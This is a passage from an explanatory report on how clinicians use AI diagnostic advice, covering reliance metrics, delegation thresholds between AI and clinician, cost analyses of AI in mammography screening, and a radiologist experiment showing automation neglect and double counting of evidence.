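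The number of cases A would gain by trusting the AI more is smaller than A's reliance loss. Suppose A halves the number of overrides but still makes 40% of them on blurred scans. A's score rises by only 6, from 878 to 884. The reliance loss drops to zero, but the discrimination loss grows from 12 to 36 because the remaining overrides are still mostly on the wrong scans. With A's present ability to pick scans, the best policy is never to override, and even that gains only 12 cases. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one loss will probably affect the other. The split is therefore more useful for describing what went wrong than for predicting what a change in trust would achieve.

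### Case-by-case measures

Researchers who collect unaided judgements mostly use simpler measures than these losses. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed at the start, and calculate two rates from the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people adopted the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Ten of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* report RAIR and nine report RSR.

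*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out formulas for these two rates and for several others. The following table applies them to the 1,000 scans.

| | Never overrides | Clinician A | Clinician B | Rational decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions that match the AI | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Disagreements decided the AI's way | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Disagreements decided correctly | 65% | 59% | 57.5% | 80% |
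| RAIR | 100% | 57% | 75% | 92% |
| RSR | 0% | 63% | 25% | 57% |

Anyone who follows the AI blindly has a higher RAIR than the rational decision-maker, and A has a higher RSR because A overrides more. Together, the two rates determine how many disagreements a person gets right, provided one also knows how many cases each is based on. But they don't provide a realistic ceiling. A perfect score would be 100% on both, but with the information available here nobody could expect to do better overall than 92% and 57%. Schemmer and colleagues call the perfect score a theoretical goal for much the same reason, since people have no way to detect an AI's random errors.

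The missing ceiling affects how to read Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Half the participants also saw highlights of the words that had influenced the AI. Without highlights, the RAIR was 29.6% and the RSR 71.9%. The researchers conclude that participants were good at recognising wrong advice but relied too little on right advice.

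Neither conclusion follows, because participants were almost as likely to take bad advice as good advice. An RSR of 71.9% means that they switched to the AI's answer in 28.1% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong, compared with 29.6% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right. The RSR was high only because they seldom switched.

The finding of under-reliance depends on how the researchers chose the reviews. The AI normally got 86% right, but each participant saw eight reviews that it had classified correctly and eight that it had got wrong. Its accuracy in the experiment was therefore 50%, while participants without highlights scored 55.5% alone. When the two disagreed, the participant was right more often than the AI. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad should have rejected all of it, for a RAIR of zero. By that standard participants relied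 on the AI too much, and their accuracy did fall slightly with its advice, to 53.9%. (If the reviews contained clues to the AI's errors, a better-informed person could have gained by following some of it.)

With highlights, participants switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. The gap between these rates was about seven points wider than without highlights, which may mean that the highlights helped people tell right advice from wrong. But each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the increase could also be due to chance.

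*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an average RAIR of 10% and an RSR of 85% in a professional dermatology task. On these averages, participants switched to the AI's answer in about 10% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and in about 15% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong, so there is no sign that they could tell good advice from bad. The RAIR is far below the roughly 85% in the ear study, but that alone doesn't show that participants underused the AI. Whether they should have followed its advice more often depends on how often it was right when it disagreed with them, which neither rate measures.

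High scores on both rates don't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but explains itself so clearly that people can always tell when it is right. Two users, Avery and Blake, are 80% and 50% accurate on their own. Both accept the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise use their own, so both rely on it almost perfectly. With the AI, Avery is 82% accurate and Blake is 55% accurate.

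### The assumptions behind the benchmark

Guo and colleagues assume that the researcher knows what the person would have decided alone. In an experiment, researchers can learn this by asking for the person's answer before showing the AI's, as in 20 of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Hospital logs usually don't contain this unaided answer, so the calculation can't be done for most of the override rates published so far. The framework also assumes that people use both their own judgment and the AI's answer. If a clinician never looks at the AI's answer, or adopts it without examining the scan, the reliance level no longer describes a choice between the two.

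A second assumption is that the decision-maker must choose either the clinician's answer or the AI's. This suits a yes-or-no diagnosis reasonably well, but it suits a drug dose or a probability much less, because people can settle on a number between the two. If the clinician estimates a patient's risk at 20%, the AI estimates 60% and the best estimate is 40%, the average beats both, so a benchmark that allows only 20% or 60% isn't a true upper limit. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation. Clinicians can also order another test, or reach a third diagnosis because the AI's answer led them to notice something. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, go further and argue that measures of reliance and of performance on the AI's own task are meaningful in some simple scenarios but miss important ways clinicians use AI successfully.

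A later framework drops the restriction to two answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, ask what score a rational decision-maker could reach with a given set of information, whatever decision she takes. The value of a new piece of information is the increase in that score when she adds it to what a person's decisions already reveal:

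Value of new information = R(decisions and new information) − R(decisions alone)

In the scan example, the clinician's decisions alone give 830 correct answers. Adding the AI's answers raises this by 60, to 890, and adding whether the scan is blurred raises it by another 30, to 920. This assumes that nothing else, such as whether an answer is positive or negative, helps to predict who is right. Without knowing which scans are blurred, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, so the clinician's opinion would add nothing to the AI's.

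The benchmark therefore depends on what information the researcher counts as available. If the clinician can see the blur but the dataset doesn't record it, an analyst would find that the AI is right in 130 of 200 disagreements and conclude that the best override rate is 0%, with a benchmark of 890. A clinician who overrode the AI on exactly the 50 blurred scans would appear to underuse it, yet score 30 above the benchmark. Even A, at 878, would score 18 above the analyst's calculated maximum of 860 for a reliance level of 50%. A score above the calculated maximum is a sign that clinicians have information missing from the dataset. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a related paper, acknowledges that its method covers only the information that researchers observe.

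Recording more information creates the opposite problem, overfitting, which makes clinicians look worse than they are at choosing which cases to override. If the dataset describes each scan in enough detail, no two scans are alike. A computer that looks up the outcomes of similar scans then finds only the scan itself, so it already has the answer. In the example, this would raise the benchmark from 920 to 960 and the apparent optimal override rate from 25% to 35%. A's reliance loss would stay at 30 cases, but the discrimination loss would rise from 12 to 52, even though A's decisions haven't changed.

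Guo and colleagues (2024) deal with this overfitting by calculating two bounds. For the upper bound, they accept the overfitting and treat the observed data as if they matched the true distribution exactly. For the lower bound, they group similar cases into a limited number of clusters and assume the decision-maker knows only which cluster a case belongs to. More clusters bring the estimate closer to the true benchmark but make it less likely to hold up on new cases, so they choose the number of clusters by testing the result on held-out data. They repeat the whole calculation on random resamples of the data to see how much the results vary.

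This calculation needs a lot of data. The ear study had only 499 disagreements, or about 38 per reader. Even five clusters would leave about eight disagreements per reader in each, too few to tell whether a particular reader should have trusted the AI more than themselves. Pooling the readers helps only if they do well and badly on the same images.

Both losses are also divided by Δ, which is close to zero when the clinician adds almost nothing to the AI. A handful of errors can then become a very large loss, so it seems safer to report the losses as numbers of cases too.

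### Three earlier experiments recalculated

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three published experiments on people advised by an AI, none of which involved clinicians. Their main results use the upper bound, which overfits, but they repeated the analysis with clusters and report that their conclusions held.

In the first experiment, Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with several kinds of AI support. They ranked the kinds of support by people's accuracy and by how often people accepted the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues found that the AI alone outperformed people in almost every condition. They also found that the benchmark was only slightly above the AI's score, so even a perfectly rational person would have gained very little from considering their own opinion. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing whether people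 and AI do better together, and we can learn little about the participants from a failure to beat the AI.

People in that experiment did better when they saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of influential words. The reliance losses were similar, but the discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy figure. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure gave people information about when the AI was right. This is puzzling because the figure was the same for every review, so it couldn't by itself show which answers to doubt. Seeing it may have led people to compare the AI's accuracy with their own confidence, but we can't tell from the data.

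The second experiment has the clearest lesson for underuse. Bansal and colleagues gave people four-option questions from the American law school admission test and advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people follow the AI too much. The recalculation partly supports this. People followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but the resulting reliance loss was very small. Most of the gap between people and the benchmark was discrimination loss, which came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Making people more sceptical of the AI in general would have improved their results little, because they needed help seeing which questions it was likely to get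 wrong.

Overfitting inflates discrimination loss in particular, so this result is somewhat suspect. But discrimination loss was also the larger of the two losses in the analysis with clusters, which makes the result more credible.

In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, both as a probability and as a yes-or-no answer. AI advice improved the probabilities but left the yes-or-no answers about as good as before. Whether the same people seem to benefit from the same advice can therefore depend on the form of the answer. The probability task also fits the framework less well, because participants could give a number between their own estimate and the AI's.

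Some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. In their appendix, where they repeat the analysis with clusters, they appear to report a higher reliance loss for this group, so it is unclear which procedure brings people closer to the optimal level of reliance. This matters for medicine because studies that ask clinicians to decide first may be changing the reliance they are trying to measure.

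## Where should the line lie between cases for the AI and cases for the clinician?

Clinicians need some sign of when an AI is likely to be wrong if they are to override it in the right cases. Many systems already provide one by giving each case a score. A score in the middle of the range usually means that the AI's prediction is uncertain. A hospital can use the scores to decide which cases to leave to the AI and which to the clinician. The delegation threshold is the score at which the better decision-maker changes from one to the other.

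To find it, the hospital needs to know how often three decision-makers go wrong at each score: the AI alone, the clinician alone, and the clinician who has seen the AI's answer. It then compares what each would cost:

Expected cost per case = (error rate × cost of an error) + cost of clinician time

The decision-maker with the lowest expected cost should decide the cases with that score.

### An example with three bands

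In this invented example, an AI has scored 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The table shows how many errors each decision-maker would make.

| AI score | Cases | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | Fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 12 (2%) | 30 (5%) | 18 (3%) | AI alone |
| Middle | 250 | 90 (36%) | 50 (20%) | 55 (22%) | Clinician alone |
| High | 150 | 9 (6%) | 15 (10%) | 12 (8%) | AI alone |
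| Total | 1,000 | 111 | 95 | 85 | 71 |

The best split gives cases with low and high scores to the AI and those with middle scores to clinicians working alone, which leaves 71 errors. Researchers who compared only the totals would find that clinicians with AI make fewer errors (85) than clinicians alone (95) or the AI alone (111). They would probably recommend showing clinicians the AI's answer every time, although that leaves 14 more errors than the split. In the middle band, clinicians make five more errors with the AI's advice than without it.

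So far the example ignores clinicians' time. In the middle band, clinicians avoid 40 of the AI's 90 errors by reading 250 cases, or one error for about every six readings. Their involvement is worthwhile if preventing one error justifies the time those six readings take. In the outer bands they make more errors than the AI, so the time they would spend is a further reason to leave those cases to the AI.

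The example also treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Suppose the AI answers "healthy" for every low score, so all 12 of its errors there are missed cases of disease. Suppose also that the clinicians' 30 errors are 4 misses and 26 false alarms. If a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, clinicians do less harm than the AI in the low band, even though they make more errors.

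With equal errors, the split can be converted into an override rate. Suppose the AI and the clinician are both wrong in 20 of the middle cases and are never both wrong in the others. Chance would produce about this much overlap if their errors were unrelated. They then disagree in 166 cases.

| AI score | Only the AI is wrong | Only the clinician is wrong | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 30 | 42 |
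| Middle | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| High | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 91 | 75 | 166 |

The clinician should decide the 100 middle disagreements and the AI the other 66, so the optimal override rate is 60% of disagreements, or 10% of all the AI's answers. A high override rate can therefore be optimal, even though the AI was right in 30 of the 100 overrides.

If clinicians couldn't see the scores, their best policy would be to override the AI in every disagreement, because they are right in 91 of the 166. The optimal rate also depends on how often the clinician and the AI are wrong on the same cases. If both were wrong in 45 of the middle cases instead of 20, the best split would stay the same and still leave 71 errors, but the middle cases would include only 50 disagreements and the optimal override rate would fall to 43%. A hospital that knows exactly where to draw the line may therefore still be unable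 to predict the override rate.

### Predicting the best split from one curve

Clinicians' error rates may change once a hospital draws the line. Those who receive only the middle band know that the AI was unsure about every case, so they may work harder or judge differently. Research on learning to defer, also called algorithmic triage, looks for the best rule for passing cases from an AI to a person, but it usually treats the person's error rate at each score as fixed. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) developed a method that allows for the change, but tested it on fact-checking, not medicine.

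The method needs a calibrated score, x, for the probability that the answer is yes. V(x) is the share of cases that people get right when they see the score x. An AI deciding alone would answer yes above 50% and no below it, so its accuracy is whichever is larger, x or 1 − x. The rule is then:

The AI decides if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x). Otherwise, the person decides.

A person who used the score perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, and neither would the rational decision-maker. So V(x) falls below the AI's accuracy only when people misuse the score, usually by giving it too little weight.

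Agarwal and colleagues call V a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything one needs to know about people's behaviour to choose the best arrangement. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on which cases the AI decides alone. If that holds, one experiment that shows people every score is enough to predict the results of arrangements that nobody has tried. Suppose the AI decides the confident cases and people are told only that the rest have, on average, a 57% chance of being true. V(57%) is 64%, so people should get about 64% of them right.

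The shape of V also shows how much to tell people. If the curve bends upwards, exact scores are best, because people do better when they see 40% for some cases and 60% for others than when they see 50% for all of them.

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could search the web, and they saw the probability that GPT-4o, which had no internet access, gave to each statement being true. People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but they did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. The best arrangement was therefore for the AI to decide those cases and for people to decide the rest after seeing the AI's probability.

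New participants then tried five arrangements in a second stage. The predictions come from the first.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people don't see individual scores | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
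| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 points. The AI's help clearly mattered when people had to decide every case. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its scores on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Such a small gain makes sense, because a score near 50% gives people little information.

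The experiment also shows why unaided error rates are a poor guide to planning. Without the AI, people correctly judged about 61% of the statements that it rated as probably false. When they learned that such a statement had a 24% chance of being true, they correctly judged 73%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the underuse almost entirely to people's overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would raise it by 0.1. Earlier work with radiologists found the reverse, so training that helps amateurs may not help professionals.

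The August 2026 version of the paper also estimates what a better AI would change. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access is right on 86.4% of the statements. Under the best split, people would decide 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's scores and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These forecasts assume people would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's. The labels are also imperfect. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label.

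The cut-offs of 33% and 69% can't carry over to medicine. About two thirds of the statements were true, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred at a screening round has breast cancer. An AI that called every woman healthy would be more than 99% accurate and find no cancers. The method allows other goals, such as one that penalises misses more heavily, as long as people's performance on that goal depends only on the score they see.

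### When clinician and AI share the same evidence

That assumption is least likely to hold when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided answers were only weakly correlated with the AI's, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The correlation may be much stronger between a radiologist and an AI that look at the same mammogram.

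*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* illustrates the value of combining two judgments with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The clinician and the AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. After one flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5%. If both flag the patient using independent evidence, it rises to 83%. Any rule that gives each case to a single decision-maker loses this benefit, so AI assistance can outperform even the best division of cases between the two.

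But suppose both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan. The second flag then adds almost no information, and the probability stays close to 6.5%. A clinician who treats it as independent confirmation will put the probability at 83% and treat many healthy people. The paper calls this mistake correlation neglect.

The model treats knowledge as a large pool of small clues. The clinician has some of them, the AI has others, and the overlap (λ) is the share of the AI's clues that the clinician already has. The clinician knows how good each source is but counts the shared clues twice. If the overlap is below one half, the AI's advice always improves the clinician's estimate, even when the AI is weak. Above one half, it helps only if the AI is good enough:

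τ(AI) > (2λ − 1) × (τ(prior) + τ(clinician))

Here τ is precision, which is higher when a source's estimates fall closer to the truth, and the prior is what one knows before examining the patient. Suppose the prior and the clinician's information are equally precise and the overlap is two thirds. If the AI is less than 67% as precise as the clinician, the clinician does better without it. Between 67% and about 111%, the clinician with AI does best, and above that, the AI does best alone. If the overlap exceeds 75%, assistance is not the best choice at any level of AI precision.

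The paper concludes that automation eventually becomes the better choice as AI improves. This follows from the assumption that clinicians never learn to discount the shared clues. The model also concerns numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no decisions, and the paper leaves measuring the overlap in real medical data to future work. Its suggestion to train AI on what clinicians miss instead of what they already see seems sensible whatever the exact thresholds are.

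### Delegation in medical imaging

Leibig and colleagues (2022) divided mammography cases using a method called decision referral. The AI clears mammograms that it rates as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to a radiologist without its prediction. A warning appears if the radiologist clears an exam that the AI rated with high confidence as containing a lesion. Health Imaging reports that the team, which included staff of the screening-software company Vara, tested the method on past data from 1,193,197 mammography studies. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain over unaided radiologists at 2.6% in sensitivity and 1.0% in specificity. Changing the threshold alone would normally raise one and lower the other.

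Dvijotham and colleagues published CoDoC (complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow) in 2023. It accepts the AI's answer when the AI is confident and otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to liver scarring. The AI was better at early scarring and radiologists at cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. By combining them case by case, the system cut the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74–92%.

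Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025) added costs to the calculation in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*. They compared radiologists alone, AI alone, and a form of delegation in which the AI clears exams below a threshold and a radiologist reads the rest. They counted the fee for the AI, the radiologist's time, follow-up tests for recalled women, and expected litigation over missed cancers.

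From these costs one can work out when an exam should go to a radiologist. Let p be the probability of cancer at a given score, and suppose the radiologist's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same at every score. The radiologist should read the exam if:

p × sensitivity × (cost of a miss − cost of follow-up) − (1 − p) × false-positive rate × cost of follow-up > cost of a reading

Suppose a reading costs 1 unit, follow-up 10 and a missed cancer 1,000, and the radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The threshold is then a cancer probability of about 0.25%, or one in 400. If a missed cancer costs 2,000, the threshold halves. In a low-risk population, far more exams fall below either threshold. This is one reason Ahsen and colleagues find that the best arrangement depends on prevalence.

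They tested their model on an earlier contest for mammography algorithms. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* reports that no single algorithm in the contest outperformed American radiologists. Delegation still cost the least, 17.5–30.1% less than radiologists alone, because an AI can be worse than radiologists overall but accurate enough to clear the easiest exams. The model also implies that automation becomes cheapest once an algorithm is accurate enough, however good the radiologists are.

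These savings go to the healthcare organisation. In the model, a missed cancer costs whatever the organisation expects to lose in court, so harm to the patient counts only to the extent that she might sue. A threshold set for patients' benefit would probably be lower, and more exams would go to radiologists. Ahsen and colleagues also treat radiologists' accuracy as fixed, the assumption that Agarwal and colleagues criticise.

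Their rule always sends high-scoring cases to a person, because they hold that people should decide on follow-up. In the three-band example, this would add six errors if clinicians read the high band without the AI, or three if they saw its answer. Warren, Venton and Young report on a study in which AI replaced the second of two readers and people settled the disagreements. The people settling them removed many of the AI's false recalls, but also overruled it for some women whose cancers were found later.

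A prospective trial has since tested delegation in a screening programme of 31,301 women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the exams, and that cancer detection and recalls each rose by about 15%. Leaving exams unread can't increase detection, so the gain presumably came from AI support on the exams radiologists did read. The additional recalls were about as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as the usual ones, which suggests that radiologists didn't simply become quicker to recall. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that workload fell by 63.6%.

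### What clinicians' time is worth

Extra recalls or licence fees can cancel out what AI saves on reading. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5% of women, the work they create would grow from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years. That increase is more than the programme would save by replacing one of its two readers with AI. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, AI saves 11,810 human readings per 1,000 women screened between ages 40 and 74, but the AI licence costs €20,840, slightly more than the €20,703 those readings would have cost.

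Costs can also determine the line almost by themselves. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* compares several arrangements for British breast screening and favours replacing both human readers with AI, which saves £160 per woman. Keeping both readers and adding AI gives the largest health gain, but costs £73 more than current practice. It adds 0.00014 years of healthy life per woman compared with replacing both readers. That is a little over an hour, worth about £3 at the evaluation's value of £20,000 per healthy year.

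In contrast, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* finds that using AI to support radiologists is preferable to using AI alone, which may detect more cancers but leads to higher costs after screening. The best line therefore depends on local costs as well as the AI's accuracy, so a hospital can't simply copy it from another country's study.

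### Proposals to separate the roles

Some researchers want to stop asking clinicians to weigh the AI's advice in every case. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who argue that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". In one of their three models, the AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's record before the radiologist interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist interprets the scan and the AI then drafts the report. The third divides cases between AI alone, radiologist alone and both together. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes and a system of clinical certification.

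Only the third model needs a delegation threshold. The other two divide the work within each case, so the radiologist still has to judge whether the AI's summary or draft is right. Separating the roles can therefore move the reliance problem to another step without solving it.

Jia and colleagues propose a version of the third model called autonomous decision support. They argue that the AI's confidence shouldn't be the only criterion, because some decisions are too serious to automate and some relevant facts lie outside the AI's data. Their example is COBIx, an AI that examines biopsies of the large bowel. If COBIx is confident that the tissue is normal and the endoscopist saw nothing abnormal, it could report the result without a pathologist. If the endoscopist did see something abnormal, a pathologist would check the biopsy, however confident the AI was. A pathologist would also examine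 every biopsy that COBIx confidently classifies as abnormal, with the AI's help. In uncertain cases, the pathologist would examine the biopsy and could request the AI's prediction. Samples from transplant patients with a suspected complication that COBIx wasn't trained to recognise would go straight to a pathologist.

The design that Jia and colleagues describe uses contextual information before anyone has to override the AI, which is an advantage over a threshold on the score alone. They do not report how many errors it would make, and each additional rule needs evidence that it sends cases to the better decision-maker.

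They also raise several objections themselves. Normal cases are usually the quickest to read, so removing 40% of cases removes much less than 40% of the work. Trainees learn what normal looks like from these cases and may see too few of them. Clinicians who see mostly abnormal cases may also overestimate how common disease is and overdiagnose it.

If the AI in the prospective mammography trial cleared almost no women with cancer, cancer would be nearly three times as common as usual among the exams that radiologists still read. Radiologists should account for this, because the same faint shadow would be more likely to be cancer. But if they assume the higher rate for patients whom no AI has screened, they will recall too many of them.

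Where the line lies also affects who is liable for the AI's errors. When an AI only advises, the clinician may take the blame for its errors without being able to judge its output. Jia and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink". Letting the AI decide some cases alone would relieve the clinician of that role in those cases, but Jia and colleagues warn that the blame could then fall on the clinicians whom the manufacturer employs to audit the AI's reports.

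## Do clinicians follow AI less than the benchmark says they should?

Many experiments have found clinicians rejecting correct AI advice, but few compare them with a decision-maker who uses the same information correctly. The most thorough comparison concerns chest X-rays. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 radiologists and estimate that they gave an AI's predictions much too little weight. The AI also made some of their decisions worse, which too little weight can't explain on its own. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the fact-checking experiment in the previous section.)

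### The radiologist experiment

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. For each patient, they moved a slider to rate how likely each abnormality was, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

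The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019. Researchers at Stanford trained it on about 224,000 X-rays, and it gives a probability for each finding from the image alone. Agarwal's team varied whether the radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The four conditions were the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the probabilities, the X-ray with the history, and the X-ray with both.

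The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists assessed a different set of 15 patients in each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. In the third, another 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two versions therefore recorded each radiologist's judgment of the same patient with and without the AI's advice.

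To set the reference standard, five chest specialists from Mount Sinai in New York read every X-ray with access to the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85. A statistical combination of the AI's score and an unaided radiologist's probability reached 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists, so using both could improve accuracy.

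When the radiologists could see the AI's probability, the average distance between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their answers came no closer to the reference standard. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, and seeing the AI's prediction increased it by 0.003, a difference well within chance. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the error by 4%. Readings with the AI also took about 4% longer.

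Gains and losses cancel out in that average. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' answers when it gave a finding a probability near zero, but made them worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and worsened the answers of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. They would never make the rational decision-maker worse on average, so the radiologists fell short of the benchmark, but not simply because they ignored the AI.

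### How much weight the radiologists gave the AI

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation that describes how a person combines their own judgement with new evidence:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(AI evidence)

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The AI evidence is how many times more common the AI's score is among patients with the disease than among those without it. The weights b and d measure how strongly the person responds to the AI and to their own judgement.

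A rational decision-maker gives the AI evidence (b) and her own evidence (d) a weight of 1 each, provided that the AI evidence includes only what she didn't already know. A person shows automation neglect if their b is lower than their d, and automation bias if it is higher.

The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own judgement. Suppose a radiologist thinks the probability of disease is 50%, and the AI provides independent evidence that favours disease by nine to one. The probability should rise to 90%. With a weight of 0.26, it rises only to 64%, because 9 to the power of 0.26 is about 1.8, and odds of 1.8 to 1 are a probability of 64%.

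Such a small response can leave a decision unchanged even when the AI's evidence should reverse it. If the radiologist starts with an 80% probability of disease and the AI's evidence is nine to one against it, the correct probability is 31%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends at 66% and still diagnoses the disease, which a log would record as an override.

The radiologists had good reason to take the AI seriously. Before they started, they saw how its accuracy compared with radiologists' in earlier research, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer questions about it correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Some radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no clear difference to their results or how they used the AI.

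### Counting the same evidence twice

Automation neglect alone can't explain why the AI made some decisions worse. A person who gives their own judgement full weight and the AI too little adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. If this partial adjustment changes their decision, the full adjustment would have changed it too. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a person never decides worse with the AI than without it, although they gain less than they could.

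The harm comes from a second error, which Agarwal's team calls signal dependence neglect, a broader form of the correlation neglect described in the previous section. The team compared three versions of their equation, and the best fit by a wide margin was one in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as entirely separate evidence, although it comes from the same X-ray they read.

Three invented cases show how the two errors interact. In the last two columns, the radiologist treats the AI's evidence as entirely new. The first of these columns uses the estimated weights, and the second gives both sources full weight.

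| Radiologist alone | AI evidence taken by itself | Part that is new to the radiologist | Correct answer | Estimated weights | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 to 1 for disease | 9 to 1 for disease | 90% | 64% | 90% |
| 80% | 9 to 1 for disease | 1.5 to 1 for disease | 86% | 86% | 97% |
| 50% | 2.4 to 1 for disease | 2 to 1 against disease | 33% | 56% | 71% |

In the second case, the AI's output mostly reflects the same shadow that led the radiologist to say 80%. The radiologist counts that shadow twice but gives the AI little weight, and the two errors happen to cancel.

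In the third case, the AI's estimate is above the average risk but should still lower the radiologist's estimate. Suppose that 15% of patients have the disease, the AI gives this patient a 30% probability, and the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow and put the probability at 50%. The AI usually gives more than 30% to patients who have both such a shadow and the disease, so 30% is evidence against disease in this patient. A radiologist who compares the 30% only with the 15% average will wrongly raise their estimate.

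The radiologists' answers showed this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it, whereas correct use of the evidence would have lowered them. They did lower their probabilities when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, which does not fit the simpler explanation that radiologists never lower their probabilities because of an AI, perhaps for fear of being sued.

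Agarwal's team also sorted the readings by the effect double counting would have. They estimated how strong the AI's evidence was by itself and how much of it was new to the radiologist.

| AI evidence taken by itself | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI | Change if used correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger than the new part | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Stronger than the new part | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
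| Points the opposite way from the new part | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes add up to almost zero when weighted by how common the groups are. Correct use of the evidence would have reduced the average error by about 0.08, or roughly a third. Some of that reduction may have little to do with the AI, because the rational decision-maker in this calculation also corrects any bias in the radiologist's own probabilities.

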